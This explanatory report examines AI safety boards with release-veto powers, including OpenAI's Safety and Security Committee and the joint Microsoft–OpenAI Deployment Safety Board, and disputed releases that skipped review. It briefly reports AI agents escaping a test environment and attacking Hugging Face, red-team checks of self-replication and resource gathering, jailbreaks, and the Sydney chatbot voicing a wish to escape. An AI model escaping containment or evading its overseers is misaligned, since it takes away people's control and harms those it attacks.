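# Voluntary AI safety boards with the power to stop a release

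## What a release veto is and how to tell whether it has worked

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large AI models at great expense and then earn the money back by selling access to them. Before the selling starts, somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough to let out. It might help a criminal break into computer networks, or it might just be a chatbot that is bad for its users' mental health. Usually the company makes this decision for itself. At OpenAI a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone standing in for him, makes the final call, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

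But the chief executive also has to make the business profitable. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), says developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing about delays caused by government, but the financial effect is the same whoever causes them. Competition adds to the pressure to release. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who lose money by refusing a release tend to find reasons to approve it, even when they are acting in good faith.

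A safety board is a standing body, inside or outside a company, whose job is to judge whether an AI product is safe to release. It exists to separate that judgement from the job of selling the product. Some boards have a release veto, which is the power to stop a release against management's wishes. It is hard to find out whether any board has used one, partly because people describe several different powers as the power to stop a model.

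### Four powers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest power a safety board can have is the power to advise, because management can ignore advice and suffer only slight embarrassment. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board of directors, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its leaders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*.

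The next kind of power is the power to delay. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised the same committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it. The news site The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could now hold up a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. With this kind of delay, the release is still expected to happen once management has fixed the problems.

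The power to halt a release is stronger, and this is the release veto proper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the committee "require mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Within a week of the signing, however, Kolter described this power to a reporter as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (Fortune, 2025). As long as management grants every request, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee can require a delay or only request one.

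A board that can dismiss the chief executive also has power over every release, because the chief executive approves them. OpenAI's directors used this power on November 17, 2023, when they fired Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the episode isn't an example of directors stopping a model. It does show that a board can have full formal authority to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the decision last a week. Directors who have no other way to block a single product have to throw the whole company into crisis to do it.

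### Who sits on these boards

Two companies can share a safety board. The main example is the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, review the most advanced models before release. In principle, the second company brings its own staff to ask questions and has its own reputation to protect. But it also stands to earn money from the release, so it is not neutral.

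A company can instead give the job to a committee of its own directors, as OpenAI did with the Safety and Security Committee. Directors have legal authority over management, which nobody else on this list has. But Schuett and colleagues observe that many company directors work part-time and depend on management for information.

Anthropic has a more unusual arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. This gives them at most indirect control over a release, because the directors they pick could overrule or replace the chief executive. It is unclear whether the directors get a say on any particular model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate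 for management to defer to the board on such a decision.

Finally, there are ethics committees made up of staff or outsiders. Microsoft's internal committee, known as AETHER, advises the company's leadership. Google once recruited eight outsiders to an advisory council, and Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of eleven. Schuett and colleagues compare the two designs. Employees get information easily because they know whom to ask, but senior managers can disband their committee at will, and members have little protection if they make themselves unpopular. Outsiders are freer to object, and a company can sign a contract making their decisions binding, but they see mostly what the company chooses to show them. If the company breaks such a contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers,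 Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts rather than the release of AI models.

### What "voluntary" means

These bodies are voluntary because no law required companies to create them. In the simplest case, the company picks the members, writes the rules and can dissolve the body. Google closed its outside council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of the people it had appointed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own safety standards body, also without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

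OpenAI's committee started out like this, but the company can no longer abolish the committee's veto by its own choice alone. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the California attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, so he had grounds to review the plan. He agreed not to object on the understanding that, among other things, the committee would keep its power to halt a release. The nonprofit must give him advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

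This is why "voluntary" is a matter of degree, which depends on how hard it would be for a company to take the power away again. Google got some bad press for dropping its council, while OpenAI would have to fight a state attorney general, and possibly a judge, to remove its committee's power. Other promises have also become legally enforceable. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, explains in its September report that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, a California AI safety law, if it breaks its published Frontier Governance Framework.

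Still, the agreement with California preserves the committee's power without obliging the members to use it. The companion contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial arm is supposed to give the committee an approval right over actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks that phrase covers. The veto is much weaker if management decides which releases raise a safety question. Not For Private Gain concludes that nobody outside knows what approval rights the committee has in practice, which seems right.

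### A test for whether a veto has worked

Suppose a company announces that it is holding back a model for safety reasons. It is tempting to conclude that the safety board did its job. But the chief executive might have made the decision alone, or a government might have leaned on him. The interesting event is an override: a safety board stops or changes a release that management wanted and expected to earn money from. An override counts in full only if all of these are true:

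1. The release was ready, or nearly so, and the company expected to earn money from it.
2. Management wanted it to go ahead.
3. The board, and not management, stopped or changed it.
4. No external pressure explains the result, meaning that no government, regulator, court or legislature compelled it or made a credible threat.

The first condition excludes refusals that cost a company very little, such as dropping a project that is years away from sale. A board that blocks such a project hasn't shown what would happen with serious revenue at stake. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our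 control’* reported. He may well be right about the size of the sacrifice, but there was no finished product to stop.

The second condition matters because an executive who already doubts a model may welcome a board's objection, which lets him blame the board when investors complain. A refusal that management welcomes does not show what would happen if management were determined to launch.

The third rules out many recent news stories. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers and did not mention a safety board. On that account, managers listened to their staff. This might protect the public as well as a veto would, but it doesn't show whether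 any board could have stopped managers who weren't listening.

A model called GPT-5.6 most clearly fails the fourth condition. Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI would at first give it only to a small group of business customers, to comply with a request from the Trump administration. The evidence for this is thin, since the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* repeats an article in The Verge, which itself relied on another outlet. OpenAI had also slowed the release of an earlier model, Astra, in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. If the official is right, external pressure doesn't explain that delay. But on the public evidence the delay fails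 the third condition, because Axios attributed it to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for testing models for severe risks.

A halt can meet the fourth condition even when governments are interested in the release, as long as they aren't the reason for the halt. Attorneys general, lawmakers and White House officials now take an interest in every major release, so perhaps no decision is ever free of pressure. If the members of OpenAI's committee halted a model on their own judgement, that would count, even though an agreement with California protects their power to do it. It wouldn't count if the attorney general had first threatened to sue over that model.

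A case that meets only some of the conditions is still useful evidence. A board that wins a short delay has shown that someone at the company listens to it, but not that it could win a serious dispute.

### Vetoes that nobody sees

Safety boards meet in private, so it is hard to tell whether they have stopped a release. In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions and requests for data before the final review had often delayed models too. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, found no public details about when or why the committee stepped in.

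So the committee had formally intervened at least twice, and the public learned of it only because of a lawsuit. The test is still hard to apply, because Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback. That might mean management respects the committee, or that management didn't much mind waiting, in which case the second condition is in doubt.

Outsiders rarely know a company's planned launch dates, so they usually can't tell a model that slipped from March to May from one that was always due in May. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", since companies have to disclose so little. Outsiders can therefore say only that nobody has documented a case of a board stopping a release. Still, a company that critics accuse of recklessness has some reason to advertise a veto that worked, so the lack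 of any such announcement is at least weak evidence that no veto has worked.

A board that never blocks a release may be weak, or it may be so effective that employees fix problems before the review because they know what the members will ask. Kolter's testimony about delays that began with a request for more data gives the second explanation some support. The members may also approve everything because nobody tells them anything alarming. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from its board or bury it in long documents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier containment failures that led up to the attack. It also found no public sign that the committee has any dedicated staff.

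Approval rates don't show which of these explanations is right. Better evidence comes from changes a company makes to a model between review and launch, from testimony under oath, and from members who quit. In 2022 nine of the eleven people on Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, which made it clear that the board's earlier silence had not meant consent.

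## How the joint Microsoft–OpenAI board reviews a model

Much of what outsiders know about the Deployment Safety Board comes from two documents dated October 26, 2023, one from Microsoft and one from OpenAI. The UK government was about to host an international summit on AI safety and had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Both replies briefly describe the board the two companies share.

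Microsoft had good reason to want a say in these reviews, because OpenAI trains its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft builds those models into its own products and sells access to them. A dangerous OpenAI model can therefore quickly cause problems for Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021 and stresses that the companies created them well before any law required them.

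### From threshold to launch

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI jointly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability high enough to need extra scrutiny. A model that crosses one needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building the model into another product, as Microsoft did when it used GPT-4 in Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot.

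It is unclear whether the board reviews each model once, before anyone outside the companies uses it, or again for every new product built on the model. A single review seems more likely, because Microsoft's internal reviewers received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and it is hard to imagine two companies convening a joint board for even a modest share of them.

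OpenAI (2023) called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment", so the board had procedures for a year or more before it had a model to use them on. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 on an older, less capable model, apparently fell below the threshold and didn't need the board's approval, even though it set off the current race between AI companies. A threshold based on capability will miss some products that matter, because a fairly weak model can still do harm if enough people use it.

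Once a model qualifies, staff write up what they know about its risks in documents Microsoft calls "artefacts". These record how the companies "mapped, measured, and managed" the risks, terms Microsoft takes from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mapping means working out what could go wrong, measuring means finding out how often and how badly it does, and managing means doing something about it. Staff draw on Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. They add results from outside testers "as appropriate", so these are not always included.

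OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 gives some idea of what such a file might contain, although OpenAI doesn't say which results went to the board. Before the public release, OpenAI asked outside experts to attack the model and look for dangerous abilities, a practice known as red-teaming. Some asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions relevant to building weapons, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning them into working attacks. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse malicious requests of this kind. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it.

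A board member reading results like these would have to judge whether saving a would-be weapons maker a few hours is bad enough to hold up a product. It is bad, but it's not clear how bad, and test results can't settle the question.

Neither company describes how the board reaches its decision. Microsoft says the review covers "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. OpenAI says the board strongly emphasizes adversarial testing and explicitly considers alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

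OpenAI also limits the board to decisions about deployment, so the board doesn't rule on earlier questions such as whether to train a model of a certain size. By the time the members see a model, OpenAI has already paid to train it, so refusing it then costs more than stopping it earlier would have.

After the joint review, Microsoft runs its own review of the finished product, because a product can have protections that the model lacks. Microsoft gives Bing Chat as its example of managing risk at both levels. After Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model, a team of specialists ran many rounds of attacks on the chatbot before a limited preview. Microsoft also developed new ways to measure how often the chatbot produced harmful content or claims its sources didn't support, and how often attempts to get round its rules succeeded. It then added filters and links to sources, capped the number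 of exchanges in a conversation and released the product in stages.

This second review is useful, but Microsoft can only use it to fix or drop its own products, not to control what OpenAI puts into ChatGPT. Of the two reviews, only the joint one could let either company's people stop a launch by the other.

### Whether the board has a veto

Neither company explicitly states in the documents that the board can block, reject or halt a release.

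OpenAI comes closest to saying that the board can stop a release. It wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", so the board can presumably withhold approval. Microsoft describes only a review, which could end in advice that management is free to ignore.

OpenAI's wording is probably the better guide because it describes what the board does at the end of the process, while Microsoft's mostly describes how staff prepare for it. The board seems to have had the power to refuse a release, at least on paper. But that power would mean little if the people who want the release could overrule the board, and neither company explains whether they can.

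The voting rules matter just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that the board has six members, three from each company. If approval has to be unanimous, any member can stop a release. If it takes a majority, four members must agree, so OpenAI needs to persuade at least one person from Microsoft. But if an OpenAI chair breaks ties, OpenAI's three members can approve a model even if everyone from Microsoft objects. All three arrangements are consistent with OpenAI's sentence about approving decisions.

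It also matters who the members are. A refusal by safety specialists whose bosses want the launch would mean much more than one by the executives who run the two companies' AI businesses, which would be management changing its mind rather than an override. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council brings leaders together for difficult decisions. Its chairs in 2023 were Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the council chooses the company's members of the joint board or can overrule them.

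It is unclear how much Microsoft's members get to see. A forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, argues that Microsoft probably lacks full, real-time access to OpenAI's models, because it launched Bing Chat on one version of GPT-4 when OpenAI already had another that it had trained further using human feedback. This is suggestive at best, since Microsoft could have had access to the better version and been unable to get it ready in time. Still, the post is right that the companies have been vague about access. If Microsoft's members depend on OpenAI for their information, they will struggle to object to a risk that OpenAI has missed or played down.

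The companies do not appear to have published any of the following:

- the capability thresholds, or the tests that show whether a model has crossed one
- the names of the members, how many come from each company, and who can remove them
- the voting rule, including what happens in a tie
- what follows a refusal, and whether either chief executive can overrule it
- a full list of the models the board has reviewed, with any changes or delays it demanded
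- whether a small trial with real users counts as a deployment

The last gap matters because a board can't veto a release that never reaches it. People later disputed whether a test in India and the release of GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the proper review.

The board had probably reviewed only a few models by October 2023. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". If GPT-4 was the first, as OpenAI wrote, the others must have followed within a few months. They might be new models or updated versions of GPT-4. Neither company reports that the board rejected any of them, but there were too few reviews to show whether it would reject a model.

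### Whose board it is

Microsoft and OpenAI both called the Deployment Safety Board a joint board in 2023, and OpenAI wrote that it approves releases by "either party". News coverage of *Musk v. Altman* often misleadingly calls it OpenAI's internal safety board. The difference matters because an internal board would answer only to OpenAI's management, which could presumably rewrite its rules or ignore it. With a joint board, a company that skips the review also breaks an arrangement with its most important business partner.

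The joint board is also easily confused with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Microsoft's internal reviews of generative AI, which Microsoft calls a "deployment safety process". In these reviews, product teams take their plans to Microsoft's responsible AI experts, who respond with recommendations and requirements. Microsoft does not present the process as a joint decision with OpenAI.

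### What became of the board

OpenAI warned in 2023 that the board's role might change. It was then writing the Preparedness Framework and planned to use lessons from the board's review of GPT-4. In its February 2025 report on its safety commitments for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) named the Safety and Security Committee as the body with authority to delay a major release. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI may have learned what it could from the joint board and then moved the work in-house, but this is a guess, since a committee of directors and a joint board could easily exist side by side.

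Microsoft's internal reviews have grown a lot. In 2024 they covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). So Microsoft had its own check on OpenAI's main models before selling them, whatever happened to the joint board. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", Microsoft's category for higher-risk applications. These counts don't show whether Microsoft would refuse a release that its leaders badly wanted.

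Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, gives the clearest account of who makes the final decision. Staff first screen the company's most advanced models with tests of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They do this at several points during training, before release, and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, staff assess it more deeply and rate its dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, a high rating means the model would give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack. Staff then have to add safeguards until the rating falls to low or medium.

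The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the results and a recommendation. The recommendation must include the case that staff have reduced the risk enough, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The officers or their delegates "will make the final decision".

This process is more open than the joint board's, because anyone can read the thresholds and see which kind of official decides. But it isn't a release veto in this report's sense, because executives have the final say. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce sufficiently, but that promise depends on the executives' willingness to admit they have found one. Microsoft's directors and internal auditors oversee the framework, but neither group gets a vote on a particular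 model.

Microsoft's framework mentions neither OpenAI nor the joint board. Microsoft wrote it mainly for models it develops itself and models from other companies that it substantially retrains. The framework doesn't clearly cover a model that Microsoft sells more or less as OpenAI delivered it, so Microsoft had little reason to mention the board, even if the board was still meeting every month.

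Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, and it is unclear whether the board survived. It may still approve every major OpenAI model, it may exist formally without reviewing models, or the companies may have quietly let it lapse. Anyone who cites the board as a current safeguard is relying on descriptions about three years old.

### Whether other companies share a board

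Other developers also rely on partners to sell their models, as Anthropic does by offering Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. These companies could set up a joint board for the same reasons as Microsoft and OpenAI. A cloud company that sells several developers' models might be a tougher reviewer, since it would lose less by refusing one model.

It is unclear from the evidence whether any other two companies have a joint board. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies for the 2023 summit. Microsoft and OpenAI described in theirs a joint board that dated back to 2021. Specialists can easily overlook such a board or decide that it doesn't count, as Schuett and colleagues apparently did in their 2023 count of ethics boards with binding powers.

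## Releases that bypassed the joint board

Former OpenAI insiders, and reporters who interviewed them, have described three incidents in 2022 and 2023 that cast doubt on how reliably OpenAI and Microsoft used the Deployment Safety Board. All three involve versions of GPT-4. The allegations are quite different, though news reports often conflate them.

| | Test in India | New GPT-4 features | GPT-4 Turbo |
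|---|---|---|---|
| When | Apparently late 2022 | Winter 2022 | 2023 |
| Allegation | Microsoft gave users the model before the joint board had reviewed it | Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three features, when it had approved one | Altman told his chief technology officer that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted the model from review |
| Did a model or feature skip a required review? | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

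A bypass is a release or test that goes ahead without the review the rules required, so only the India test clearly qualifies.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, described the test to a jury in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI. But Microsoft has also admitted that it released the model before the board evaluated it.

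The exact date of the test is less certain. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had reported unsettling replies from a Bing chatbot called Sydney on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That user may have been talking to GPT-4 or to an older model, since Microsoft had by then been testing chatbots in India for about two years.

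In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that staff suspected Microsoft had added a new GPT-4 version to Bing without testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. This reaction was reasonable at the time, since Kokotajlo was reporting what his colleagues believed and Microsoft denied it.

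His colleagues were right about the model. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw had told the Times that the India tests did not involve GPT-4, and that Microsoft confirmed they did after the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026. Madhyamam is summarising other people's reporting, and Microsoft may have corrected itself sooner. Either way, outsiders first heard about the bypass more than a year after it happened, and only because a former employee was willing to talk.

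When Microsoft described the joint review to the UK government in October 2023, it correctly gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been reviewed, but it did not mention that people in India had used the model first. Microsoft could argue that a limited trial is not a deployment, and the argument isn't absurd, since the companies never defined the term. Still, it is hard to see what the rule's phrase "downstream deployment" means if it doesn't cover putting a model into a search engine and letting the public talk to it.

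Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, puts more of the blame on Altman. Summarising an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a book about Altman in 2025, he wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the joint board's approval. Both could be true, because OpenAI's staff might have objected while Altman chose not to. The difference matters because a joint board has no obvious way to respond if the managers of both companies ignored it together, rather than Microsoft acting alone.

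In either case, Microsoft could ship first because it had the model and owned the search engine. Microsoft had agreed to get the joint board's approval, but Bing would run without that approval. The check each company is supposed to have on the other fails if one of them can launch the product and discuss it afterwards.

In a similar case, Microsoft brought GPT-4 to Bing users more widely in February 2023 despite OpenAI's doubts, though on the available evidence this launch didn't bypass the board. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to take its time, because it might take a while to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead anyway. Soon afterwards the chatbot showed roughly the problem OpenAI had warned about when it told Kevin Roose, a New York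 Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

### How much the India test mattered

Campbell told the jury that the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under cross-examination she also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These concessions make her more believable because they didn't help the side that called her.

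Thezvi takes a much darker view, arguing that Sydney's behaviour ended up in the training data of later models, so releasing it plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. This seems a weak objection to the India test, because most of what people wrote about Sydney dates from the public launch in 2023, when Roose's conversation was on the front page of the New York Times. Only a little dates from the obscure Indian trial the year before.

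Campbell's argument is better because it holds even if the model was harmless. A company that skips a review when the stakes are low learns that it can skip reviews. When a later model is dangerous, it will probably also be more valuable, and the people who want to launch it will remember that nothing bad happened last time. A rule that covers harmless tests may be a bad rule, but the two companies should have changed it before the test rather than ignoring it.

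No one seems to have faced consequences either. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam. GPT-4 was the joint board's first case, and one of the two companies had let the public use it without waiting for the board.

### What Altman told the directors about GPT-4's features

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. This account comes from Hagey's book, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

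Hagey relied on accounts from insiders, so the specific claim about three features is weaker evidence than sworn testimony. Toner has publicly supported the general picture. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions", according to the New York Post's *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO*. The information concerned "the small number of formal safety processes that the company did have in place", a phrase that *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) quotes in full but credits to the whole board. Toner wasn't under oath in that interview, but she was in her video testimony for the 2026 trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance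 to oversight. The testimony quoted there doesn't mention the three features.

Altman may have had bad information himself, or he may have counted features that he expected the joint board to approve shortly. Toner thinks the directors gave him too much benefit of the doubt because of such innocent explanations. According to Fortune (2024), she said in an interview that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who fired him in November 2023 concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

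It is also unclear from Hagey's account, as summarised, whether OpenAI bypassed the joint board. OpenAI may have released the two unapproved features anyway, which would be a bypass, or held them back until the board agreed, in which case Altman misinformed the directors but the review worked.

If the joint board really had approved only one of three controversial features, it wasn't simply approving everything that OpenAI wanted, a point in its favor that commentators tend to miss. It might have refused the other two or not got round to them. A refusal would be the closest thing to a release veto in the joint board's known history, although nobody has shown that management wanted to launch those features immediately or expected to earn money from them.

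The directors were poorly placed to catch a mistake like this because they did not sit on the joint board and heard about its decisions mainly from the CEO, whose company those decisions constrained. In her deposition, McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

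Altman, for example, attended a meeting of the directors and did not mention the India test. McCauley heard about it informally after the meeting. Madhyamam writes that nobody had disclosed the test to OpenAI's "leadership", which is hard to reconcile with its report that OpenAI had advised against it. Presumably some managers knew about the test and the directors didn't.

The directors also did little to find things out for themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, describes an encounter with the directors that led him to believe they had not tried the model. He also gathered that they didn't know about its jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to make a model ignore its safety training.

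ChatGPT apparently fell below the joint board's threshold, so its launch didn't bypass it, but Toner said that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence deserves some caution, but on this point she agrees with Toner, who has no such connection.

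Directors can partly protect themselves by asking for documents instead of assurances, but a director who trusts the chief executive has no reason to ask. Toner found out how many features the joint board had approved only after she suspected that something was wrong.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The last dispute is about what Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as the company prepared to release a new model. He said the legal department had decided that the model didn't need to go through the joint board. In a recorded deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said "No," according to a Verge report reproduced by TechYes (2026).

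Murati testified that she had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went to the board anyway.

In reporters' accounts of her testimony, Murati didn't name the model. The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Hagey had done the same a year earlier, and they are probably right. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

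Murati's evidence seems more credible because she gave it under threat of perjury, which Dupré (2026) stresses in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Although she now runs a rival AI company, she doesn't come across as trying to destroy Altman. She called her criticism "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

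Hagey's version agrees with hers and adds that Kwon denied saying what Altman attributed to him. According to thezvi's summary, Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who helped remove Altman, had collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, largely supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack channel. The Turbo story was one of them. Hagey's account and the testimony may therefore both come from Murati, and Kwon's reported denial is the main evidence that doesn't rest on her word alone.

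Altman might not have lied, even if everyone is describing the conversations accurately. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and a busy chief executive could hear "this probably doesn't need a full review" as "this doesn't need a review". Murati could not know for certain what Kwon had told Altman, only what he had told her.

Under the published rule, if GPT-4 was above the capability threshold, GPT-4 Turbo was too, because it was about as capable. It therefore needed the joint board's review unless the companies had agreed on an exception for updates. There was a reasonable argument for an exemption, since the board had already reviewed GPT-4 and a cheaper version of the same model arguably added little risk. Even Thezvi, who is very hard on Altman, accepts that skipping the review would have been defensible.

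This kind of argument can make a safety board ineffective without anyone defying or overruling it. An executive who wants to avoid a review can say that the rule doesn't apply this time, and if he says that the lawyers agree, most colleagues will believe him. The board never finds out that it had anything to review. Developers now update their models all the time, so the excuse "it's only a new version" would apply to a great many releases.

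### Whether it matters that the review took place

The best defence of OpenAI is that, by Murati's account, the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release. The board did its job in that case, so it is odd to cite it as evidence against the board.

This defence succeeds against the claim, made by Musk's lawyers at the trial, that Turbo bypassed the board. One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo based his questions on facts he expected to prove, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

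Schizer wasn't vouching for Molo's facts, and Murati's sworn testimony contradicts the first half of them. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case, and one of Microsoft's lawyers attacked him for knowing nothing about AI technology. That criticism is irrelevant because he was discussing what directors should tolerate from a chief executive, which has little to do with how a language model works. His opinion about false statements also doesn't depend on the claim that the review never happened. If Altman knowingly misquoted the lawyers, the directors had good reason to object, whatever happened to the model.

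The defence is much less reassuring about how the system worked. The review took place because Murati decided to contact the lawyer. Had she been busier or more trusting, GPT-4 Turbo would presumably have been released without it. A safeguard that depends on one executive double-checking another is better than nothing, but it is a weak veto.

### How news reports mix up the incidents

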